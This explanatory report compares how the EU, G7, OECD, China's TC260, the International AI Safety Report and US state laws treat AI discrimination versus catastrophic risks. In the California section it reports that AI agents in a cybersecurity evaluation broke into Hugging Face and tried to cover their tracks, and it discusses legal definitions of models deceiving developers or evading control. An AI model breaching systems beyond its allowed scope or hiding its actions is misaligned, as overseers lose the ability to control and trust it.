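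Understaffing would probably also lead the Office to check the fixed list first. The chairs supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines. A missing CBRN assessment is easy to spot, because every signatory must have one. Challenging a company's decision to leave out discrimination is harder, because an official has to read the reasoning, know the research on bias and be prepared to defend a contested interpretation of the Act.

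Lawmakers can also act directly against a harm that drafters left off the main list, as they did with abusive imagery. No draft of the Code included it among the main risks, and the final Code gives it the same status as discrimination. But the 2026 amendments to the Act prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The same amendments postpone the rules on hiring tools to 2 December 2027.

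## International documents: the G7 code, China's framework and the International AI Safety Report

Three other prominent documents list AI risks: a code of conduct from the G7 governments, a framework from a Chinese standards committee, and the International AI Safety Report, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All three have covered both algorithmic bias and weapons, though the Safety Report dropped its chapter on bias in 2026. No regulator can fine a developer for ignoring these documents, whereas the EU's AI Office can fine one that ignores a systemic risk.

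### The G7's seven risks

The G7 governments began what they called the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven voluntary actions. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, and the governments named seven for developers to consider when they design their tests:

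- CBRN weapons, including help for people who don't work for a state
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, such as a system that interferes with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- societal risks, including harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a community or a whole field of activity

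The list does not name loss of control, and its closest entry is self-replication. CBRN weapons appear only in the list, while bias comes up elsewhere in the code. The G7 asked developers to discuss bias and discrimination in public reports on significant new models, to make avoiding harmful bias a research priority, and to manage their training data to reduce it.

Developers have a very light duty towards the listed risks. They "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", so a company could comply by discussing hiring discrimination at one meeting. Under the code, organisations should also not develop or deploy systems in ways that are particularly harmful to individuals or communities, facilitate terrorism, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. This rule could cover both a discriminatory hiring model and one that helps with pathogens, but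 the G7 set no threshold for either and left each company to judge its own case.

### What developers told the OECD

The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the answers.

Nineteen organisations sent the first batch of reports. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists them all. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese telecoms companies and a preparatory school, but not Amazon, Meta or xAI. When the OECD analysed the answers in *How are AI developers managing risks?* in September 2025, it had 20 submissions. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives a final count of 25 for the first round.

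The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, organised by risk-management task (such as finding risks, securing systems and informing the public) rather than by the G7's list of risks. The OECD's summaries therefore give only a general picture of how organisations treat each kind of harm. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations that develop highly capable models have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. The OECD also reported that organisations fund research into detecting bias and evaluating fairness, and that they protect privacy by using encryption and collecting less data. A few organisations were also looking into security concerns about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

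Larger technology firms had more advanced practices, particularly for systemic and society-wide risks, as the OECD (2025) noted when it released the analysis.

This resembles the pattern in NIST's Profile, which has more detailed tests for bias but sets release thresholds for weapons. A company must act when a model crosses a capability threshold, while a research project on fairness may never affect a release. The resemblance is only suggestive because the OECD's summaries do not count how many organisations did each of these things.

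The answers are also hard to check. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 submissions, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages; nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models and ten did both, so readers often couldn't compare two developers' models.

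Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" They also found that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail and instead linked to documents they had already published.

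Suppose two companies both write that they test their models for hiring bias before release. One compared 100 applications from each of two groups, and the other compared 19,000 from each. A gap in shortlisting rates of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance in the first test, compared with about 1 point in the second. The companies' answers would read the same, and an applicant could not learn from either one how large the measured gap was or whether the company released the model anyway.

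Publishing scores would help, but the participating organisations strongly opposed any ranking of the reports. They told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to a large gap would look worse than one that never measured it. It would be better to ask every developer for the same few figures, so that readers could see who had left them out. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures and setting some minimum expectations for the reports' content.

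The OECD has since opened a second version of the questionnaire to a wider range of organisations. It set a cut-off of 1 September 2026 for reports to feed into its next review.

### China's three classes of risk

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024, and none of the versions is a binding regulation.

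TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorted risks into two classes, those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. The law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) places bias and discrimination in the first class, among the faults of models and algorithms. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a third class of "derivative" risks, the wider effects of large-scale use on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by Europe's standards liaison office in China, gives job losses and pressure on energy supplies as examples.

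The three subjects most relevant here fall into different classes:

| Class in version 2.0 | Discrimination | Weapons and control |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | Bias as a technical fault | |
| Application risks | | Knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons |
| Derivative risks | Bias that AI amplifies across society | AI that escapes human control |

Discrimination appears twice because the committee treats it as both a cause and an effect. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) lists bias among the technical risks, while SESEC reports its amplification among the derivative ones. A CV-ranking model trained mostly on men's careers has a technical fault, which its developer can look for and correct. If thousands of employers use similar models and women's employment falls, the harm is larger than any one developer can measure. NIST put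 homogenization, a related problem, in the same category as bias.

The placement of weapons knowledge is also fairly clear. China Daily (2025) reported it among the "real-world threats", and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* puts it under application risks, with AI beyond human control under derivative ones. (Geopolitechs also credits version 1.0 with three classes, which the official text does not support.)

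*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the safeguards that TC260 paired with these risks. The committee wanted developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. NIST had a similar policy in its 2024 draft but dropped it. For loss of control, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which begins with the need for humans to keep the final decision.

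The safeguards are much vaguer for models that anyone can download and modify. TC260 warned that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones and that one model's flaws could spread to everything built on it. To address the spread of flaws, it said only that assessment "should be strengthened".

### How China grades severity

Version 2.0 of China's framework introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on what people use the system for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

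None of these factors is a probability, so an official can grade a system without guessing how often terrorists will try to use it. That guess made the expected losses in the first section so unstable. Counting scale separately also gives present harms more weight, because a mediocre hiring tool can affect millions of people.

The factors are hard to combine. A simple CV-ranking tool that ten thousand employers use and an advanced agent that runs equipment in one virology laboratory both have sensitive uses, but the hiring tool rates higher on scale and the agent rates higher on intelligence. Which one ranks as the greater risk depends on which factor counts for more. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme relatively high-level. TC260 asked the regulators of each sector to adapt it, and a labour regulator and a health regulator might reasonably choose different weights.

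The grades also show little about which risks the Chinese government cares about most. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the framework and observe that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, while discrimination, privacy and jobs have had a supplementary role.

### Version 3.0

TC260 released the current version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and the appendix on grading. It adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up 14 of the English version's roughly 80 pages. China Daily's commentary *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) also focuses on agents.

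Loss of control has been prominent in the framework since version 2.0, when TC260 added a governing principle on keeping AI under human control. Preventing loss of control is still part of one of the five principles, and none of the five headings mentions fairness or discrimination. In the preface, TC260 warns of automated cyber attacks, digital risks that spread into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control, but does not mention bias. TC260 also makes innovation and development the first priority, so the framework is meant to promote AI as well as restrain it.

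Chinese officials describe the new version as more practical. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China's state radio, says the new version puts more stress on grading risks and matching safeguards to the grade. One of the experts it quotes, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Such a system would go well beyond the OECD's questionnaire if regulators applied it to every kind of harm. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said in the same report that China still lacked some security tests, namely regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

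### The Safety Report drops its bias chapter

The International AI Safety Report differs from the other two documents in purpose. It assesses the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people could reduce that harm. It does not recommend particular policies or place duties on anyone.

The British government commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, count more than 100 contributing experts. The second edition, with Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) as its writers, has noticeably fewer chapters on risk:

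| Type of risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attack | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyber attacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunction | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

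The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists bias alongside loss of control as a way in which AI can malfunction. According to Computer Weekly's summary, biased systems could distribute resources unequally, reinforce stereotypes and systematically neglect some groups or viewpoints. The report attributes part of the problem to training data that heavily over-represents English-speaking and Western cultures.

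The International AI Safety Report 2026 drops the chapter on bias without merging it into another. It keeps a chapter on reliability, but that chapter covers systems that invent facts or fail at tasks rather than bias. The report also drops the chapters on privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the research divide.

They gave scope as the reason. The second edition was limited to "emerging risks", by which they meant risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They presented it as a complement to work on broader concerns such as fairness and privacy, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. They did not claim that the evidence on bias had weakened or that the problem was solved.

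This is close to the dispute over "specific to" in the EU AI Act, and the same objection applies. Small, old models also produce false information, and people make abusive images with models that are far from the frontier, yet the report still covers both subjects. Fears about jobs are also much older than the latest models. A strict frontier test would have removed more subjects. The aim may have been a shorter report on the subjects where governments most needed help, which would be reasonable but is different from limiting the report to frontier risks.

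The report's secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, which had announced a year earlier that it would not focus on bias. The cuts to the report were broad, which suggests a general narrowing of its scope. There is no public evidence that the institute asked for them, although the timing is suspicious.

The series also includes a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed technical safeguards and risk management. As an example, they noted that three leading developers had applied stronger safeguards to new models because of concern about biological weapons. There was no comparable news of companies acting on bias.

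### Who decides the list, and what depends on it

The G7 list is a political agreement among seven governments and the EU, and each developer decides how much attention is appropriate. In China, a committee under the regulator makes that decision, although Sheehan and Singer note that companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0. The Safety Report's chair and writers are responsible for its list, with advice from a panel that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated. The panel members named in the 2026 edition include China, India and the EU, but not the United States.

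EU lawmakers included most of the G7 list in Recital 110 of the AI Act, in the passage on risks that "international approaches" had identified. The entry on chain reactions is almost word for word the same. Although the G7 list is voluntary, its inclusion of discrimination could therefore be used to interpret a binding law. Campaigners could make this argument when the EU Code treated discrimination as an optional risk.

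China's framework has a more direct route to legal force. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, covering the labelling of AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with NIST's. The early labelling standards suggest that the government started with content because it was already concerned about it.

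Other drafters may rely on the Safety Report, although nothing depends on it directly. When the chairs of the EU Code, including Bengio, chose their main risks in December 2024, one of their criteria was whether international bodies already recognised a risk. The 2026 report has chapters that cover, at least in part, all four risks on the Code's final list. If future drafters apply the same criterion, the lack of a chapter on discrimination could count against including it, even though the report omits that chapter because of its scope.

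## US states: separate laws for discrimination and frontier AI

American states have mostly dealt with discrimination and catastrophic risks in separate statutes. Colorado regulated automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, while California and New York regulated the few companies that train the most powerful models. Texas addressed several harms in a single act. A state attorney general or regulator can enforce each of these laws, but nobody can enforce the G7 code or NIST's Profile.

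### Colorado's law of 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* in May 2024. According to the National Law Review, he had reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

The legislature defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, age, disability or limited English proficiency. Because it included impact, the definition covered tools that were unintentionally unfair, but only where the effect was already unlawful. It exempted companies' own tests for discrimination and efforts to widen applicant pools to increase diversity.

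The law applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". Such a decision significantly affects whether a Colorado resident gets education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on what terms. Coverage did not depend on how capable the system was, so a crude scoring model counted if a landlord used it to reject tenants.

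Both the developer of a tool and its deployer (an employer, for example) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. The developer had to tell employers how it had tested the tool and what its limits were. The employer had to:

- run a risk-management programme
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool
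- check at least once a year that the tool was not discriminating
- tell applicants about the tool, and give rejected ones the reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal
- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination

The legislature did not choose a test, set a minimum sample or limit the gap between groups. An impact assessment only had to include "any metrics used", so a weak test might have been enough. The law also did not state when an employer must withdraw a tool, although an employer that kept using a tool it knew was discriminating would have struggled to show reasonable care.

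### The 2026 replacement

Colorado never enforced this law. Legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and xAI challenged it in federal court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which had broad support from both parties according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, so the old duties might have applied for six months. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce them during that time.

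Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worries about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law's focus as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The law imposes no duty of care and requires no impact assessments or yearly checks for discrimination. An employer must tell applicants that an automated tool will influence the decision. If the employer rejects them, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days. On request, it must let them correct wrong data and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply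 default to the tool's output.

These rights help with individual mistakes more than with bias. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 equally qualified applicants from each of two groups and shortlists 500 from the majority and 400 from a minority. Of the 600 minority applicants it rejects, 100 would have got through at the majority's rate. If 30 of the 600 (5%) ask for a review, about five of them will be among those 100. Even if the reviewer corrects all five cases, about 95 people stay off the shortlist, and the reviews don't require anyone to compare the two groups.

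The legislature also narrowed what developers must disclose, from "reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination in the 2024 law to known risks in the new one. A developer that never tests for bias may therefore have nothing to report.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes a more favourable view, describing the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This view has some merit. The new law confirms that developers as well as employers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, divides the fault between them, and voids contracts in which one of them agrees to cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts. Giving all the required notices is no defence to a discrimination claim. But a claimant needs evidence of a pattern, and the attorney general could have demanded some of that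 evidence under the 2024 law by asking for the impact assessments.

Enforcement will probably be light at first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra post. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

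### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals only with catastrophic risk. Its definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

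- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A biased hiring model could cost applicants $2 billion in wages and still fall outside this definition, because the loss builds up over thousands of decisions and ranking CVs isn't on the list. The list also omits large-scale manipulation, one of the four main risks in the EU Code.

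A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Because the threshold is based on computing power rather than ability, a company that trained a dangerous model efficiently could stay below it. Most of the duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

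Large developers must publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds, safeguards and use of outside evaluators. They must summarise their test results when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of risks from their internal use of models. The legislature let companies set their own thresholds but required them to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model that reaches a certain capability, releasing the model anyway would break the law. The company could weaken that promise, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

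The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. Bad publicity and protected whistleblowers may deter companies more than the fine does.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

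An incident in July 2026 shows how narrow this is. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a Reuters report that investigators found the agents had tried to cover their tracks. Because there were no reported injuries and no billion-dollar loss, the duty to report probably depended on the deception clause, and therefore on what the evaluation was designed to elicit.

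Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act closely with California's law and gave the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same maximum penalty as California's, $1 million per violation. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the result as narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025.

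| Law | Regulated party | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers of decision tools | Consequential decisions | Reasonable care against discrimination; yearly assessments | Attorney general | Never enforced; being replaced |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of decision tools | Consequential decisions | Notices, explanations, human review | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
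| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Training above 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
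| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers of AI, including public bodies | Mostly, intent to cause a listed harm | Refrain from the banned practice | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |

### Why the two subjects ended up in separate laws

The two kinds of law apply to different companies. Colorado's discrimination law covers any employer, bank or landlord that relies on a decision tool, along with the tool's developer. California's frontier AI law applies in full to perhaps a dozen companies. A single statute covering both would have needed two definitions of who must comply, two sets of duties and probably two enforcers.

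The two kinds of law also rely on different evidence. An employer can check for discrimination by counting the people its tool rejected. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to study, California's frontier AI law relies on tests before release, incident reports and whistleblowers.

Legal tradition also made a difference. Colorado's legislators could borrow the protected groups and the idea of unlawful impact from discrimination law, and they placed the act in the state's consumer-protection code. California's legislators had no comparable body of law for AI catastrophes, so they required practices that the major developers already followed voluntarily, as the legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings. This gave the companies less reason to object than thousands of employers would have had if faced with a new yearly assessment.

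Different groups also lobbied on each subject. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of SB 53, lists the bill's sponsors as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In Colorado, business groups have argued over the discrimination rules with organisations that defend privacy and consumers.

### Texas: several harms, one test of intent

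Texas looks like an exception to the pattern of separate laws. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the codified part of House Bill 149, bans developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. It also bans AI made with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or made solely to infringe constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Public bodies may not use AI for social scoring or some kinds of biometric identification.

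All of these harms already occur, and the act doesn't address weapons or loss of control. Its ban on encouraging violence might apply to a chatbot built to urge people to commit attacks, but it wouldn't apply to a model that answers a virology question from someone already planning an attack.

The act's duties are limited even for present harms. A worse result for one group is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent to discriminate, so the hiring tool in the Colorado example would be lawful under this act unless someone meant it to disfavour the minority. A general image generator that people use to make sexual deepfakes is probably lawful too, because making them isn't the generator's sole purpose. The act requires no tests, and the attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, and up to $40,000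 a day for a continuing one.

The Texas Legislature had earlier considered *H.B. No. 1709*, a bill by the same sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, that was closer to Colorado's approach because it also regulated "high-risk" systems.

### How NIST's framework enters state law

Combined frameworks nevertheless appear in these laws as a legal defence. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a company that found and fixed a violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review could defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with the "latest version" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It could instead rely on an equivalent framework or one the attorney general designated.

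Because Colorado's defence referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, a federal agency had some control over the state's discrimination law. If NIST cut its material on bias, as a broad reading of the White House's order would require, companies could, without any vote by Colorado's legislators, meet NIST's part of the defence with less work on bias. The legislators had required substitute frameworks to be substantially as strict as the state law, but they set no such condition for NIST's own framework.

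The damage would have been limited, because a company still had to follow the ISO standard and cure the violation, and the attorney general could have set further requirements for the defence. California was more careful with a similar arrangement. Its emergency office may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter, and it must withdraw the permission if they no longer are.

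Colorado's new law doesn't mention NIST, so among these states the problem now arises mainly in Texas. A defendant there isn't liable if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A recruiter accused of discrimination could therefore base part of its defence on complying with a document that also covers pathogens. NIST allows organisations to skip the actions on weapons, and the legislature didn't define substantial compliance, so the recruiter could presumably skip them.

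If NIST removed harmful bias from the Profile, the recruiter could skip that too. This would probably change few cases, because Texas bans only intentional discrimination and a company usually knows its own intent without a review, though a large one might discover that an employee or supplier had intended to discriminate. A company that found the violation through red-teaming wouldn't need to rely on NIST at all. The change would have mattered much more in Colorado, where the 2024 law also covered unintended effects.

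### Federal attempts to override state laws

The first major federal proposal treated all state AI laws alike. In June 2025, a draft budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing these laws for ten years, and states that enforced them anyway would have risked losing federal money. When the Texas governor signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he told state agencies to protect that funding if the ban passed. Congress dropped the ban from the final bill.

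President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That wording could cover frontier laws as well as discrimination laws, but the example the order named was Colorado's discrimination law. Trump objected that banning algorithmic discrimination might lead models to give false results. This objection is partly valid where groups really differ in the outcome a tool predicts, since closing the gap can then make the predictions less accurate, but it doesn't apply where the applicants are equally qualified, as in the example above.

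The administration has meanwhile begun addressing frontier risks itself. Its voluntary testing framework reportedly covers only the cyber capabilities of closed models, and asks developers for up to 30 days' access before release. Lau and colleagues also describe a letter in which five Democratic senators questioned a Commerce Department directive that had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Federal officials therefore seem to object less to oversight of frontier models, at least when it is federal, than to rules on discrimination.

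Developments in the states fit that preference, but the federal government may not have caused many of them. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and a company filed the lawsuit that led to the court order. New York also weakened its frontier law, mainly because the governor thought it was too vague. California's law has been in force throughout.

### The case for and against separation

The best argument for separate laws is that each can be specific. California's legislators wrote that they favoured "targeted interventions" and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Guidance on the theft of model weights would not help a small lender in Colorado. Both the 2024 Colorado law and SB 53 gave companies firmer duties than NIST's Profile does on the same subjects.

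The main drawback of separate laws is the gap between them. As in the EU, a recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot is a hard case. SB 53 doesn't require the chatbot's developer to test for bias. Colorado's new law excludes consumer chatbots that nobody markets for consequential decisions, provided that their terms of use forbid such use. The developer therefore probably has no duty under either law to look for bias. The recruiter's firm remains liable under ordinary discrimination law.

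The other risks in NIST's Profile may help protect its material on bias, and a law that covers only discrimination also lacks that protection. Putting discrimination and frontier AI in one statute might have helped in Colorado's legislature, where members could have traded one part for another. It would have helped less in court, because a combined law would probably have had a clause like SB 53's, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a judge strikes down one part.

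A state can cover both discrimination and frontier AI with separate laws. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. The state will then have rules on both subjects. But the privacy regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, so many automated systems may fall outside them.

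## National risk registers as a precedent

Governments were ranking very different dangers in one document long before anyone wrote an AI framework. Britain has published a national risk register since 2008, according to Tech Monitor. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 risks, including terrorist attacks, floods, power cuts and pandemics. Officials have therefore had many years of practice at comparing risks that have little in common. They ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks before one happened.

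### How British officials score a risk

Each risk belongs to a government department, whose officials begin by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely ones. They use such a scenario for every risk because they would otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

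The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period is shorter for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly. Most attacks have no long record of past events, so officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets.

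Officials assess impact across seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage, and effects on the environment and on Britain's relations with other countries. They combine these into one score, and panels of outside experts challenge the results. The scales below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), which gives only some of the impact measures.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
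|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up means roughly five times the likelihood, five times the deaths or ten times the cost. If the steps were equal increments, a grid large enough to show a pandemic would squeeze almost every other risk into one corner.

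### What the grid hides

Officials gave two of the diseases in the 2025 register neighbouring places on the grid:

| | Pandemic | Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 4 | 4 |
| Impact score | 5 | 4 |
| People who fall ill | About 34 million | Up to 2,000 |
| Deaths | Up to 840,000 | Up to 500 |

The pandemic is one step worse than the outbreak on the grid but would kill 1,680 times as many people. Multiplying each risk's two scores gives 20 for the pandemic, 25% more than the outbreak's 16.

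The main reason is that the top band has no upper limit. If the bands kept rising fivefold, the fifth would end at 5,000 deaths and the pandemic would score 9. This would be a serious problem for a list of AI risks, because a cyber attack that killed 1,500 people would score 5, the same as the loss of human control that MIRI fears, which could threaten human survival.

The two time horizons also affect the ranking. Suppose a terrorist release of a pathogen and an accidental laboratory leak each have a 2% chance of happening per year. The attack, assessed over two years, has a 4% chance and scores 3, while the leak, assessed over five years, has a chance of nearly 10% and scores 4. The leak scores higher only because officials assessed it over a longer period. The different time horizons would also skew a comparison between an AI-assisted attack and an accidental loss of control.

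Officials also group some of the most sensitive risks and plot the average of their scores. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noticed that cyber attacks on infrastructure were rated "moderate" as a group, although a failure of the national electricity grid, which such an attack could cause, was rated separately as "catastrophic". A company that averaged its model's performance across many kinds of misuse could hide its worst result in the same way.

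Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical risk grid can reliably rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The British scale has the same weakness. A risk with a 6% chance of killing 250 people scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. A risk with a 4% chance of killing 1,000 people scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, so it looks less serious, even though its expected deaths are 40, compared with 15 for the first.

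Cox found that grids do worst when the likelier risks are also the milder ones, and can then be worse than choosing at random. AI risks roughly fit this pattern, because a single biased decision is likelier and milder than an AI catastrophe.

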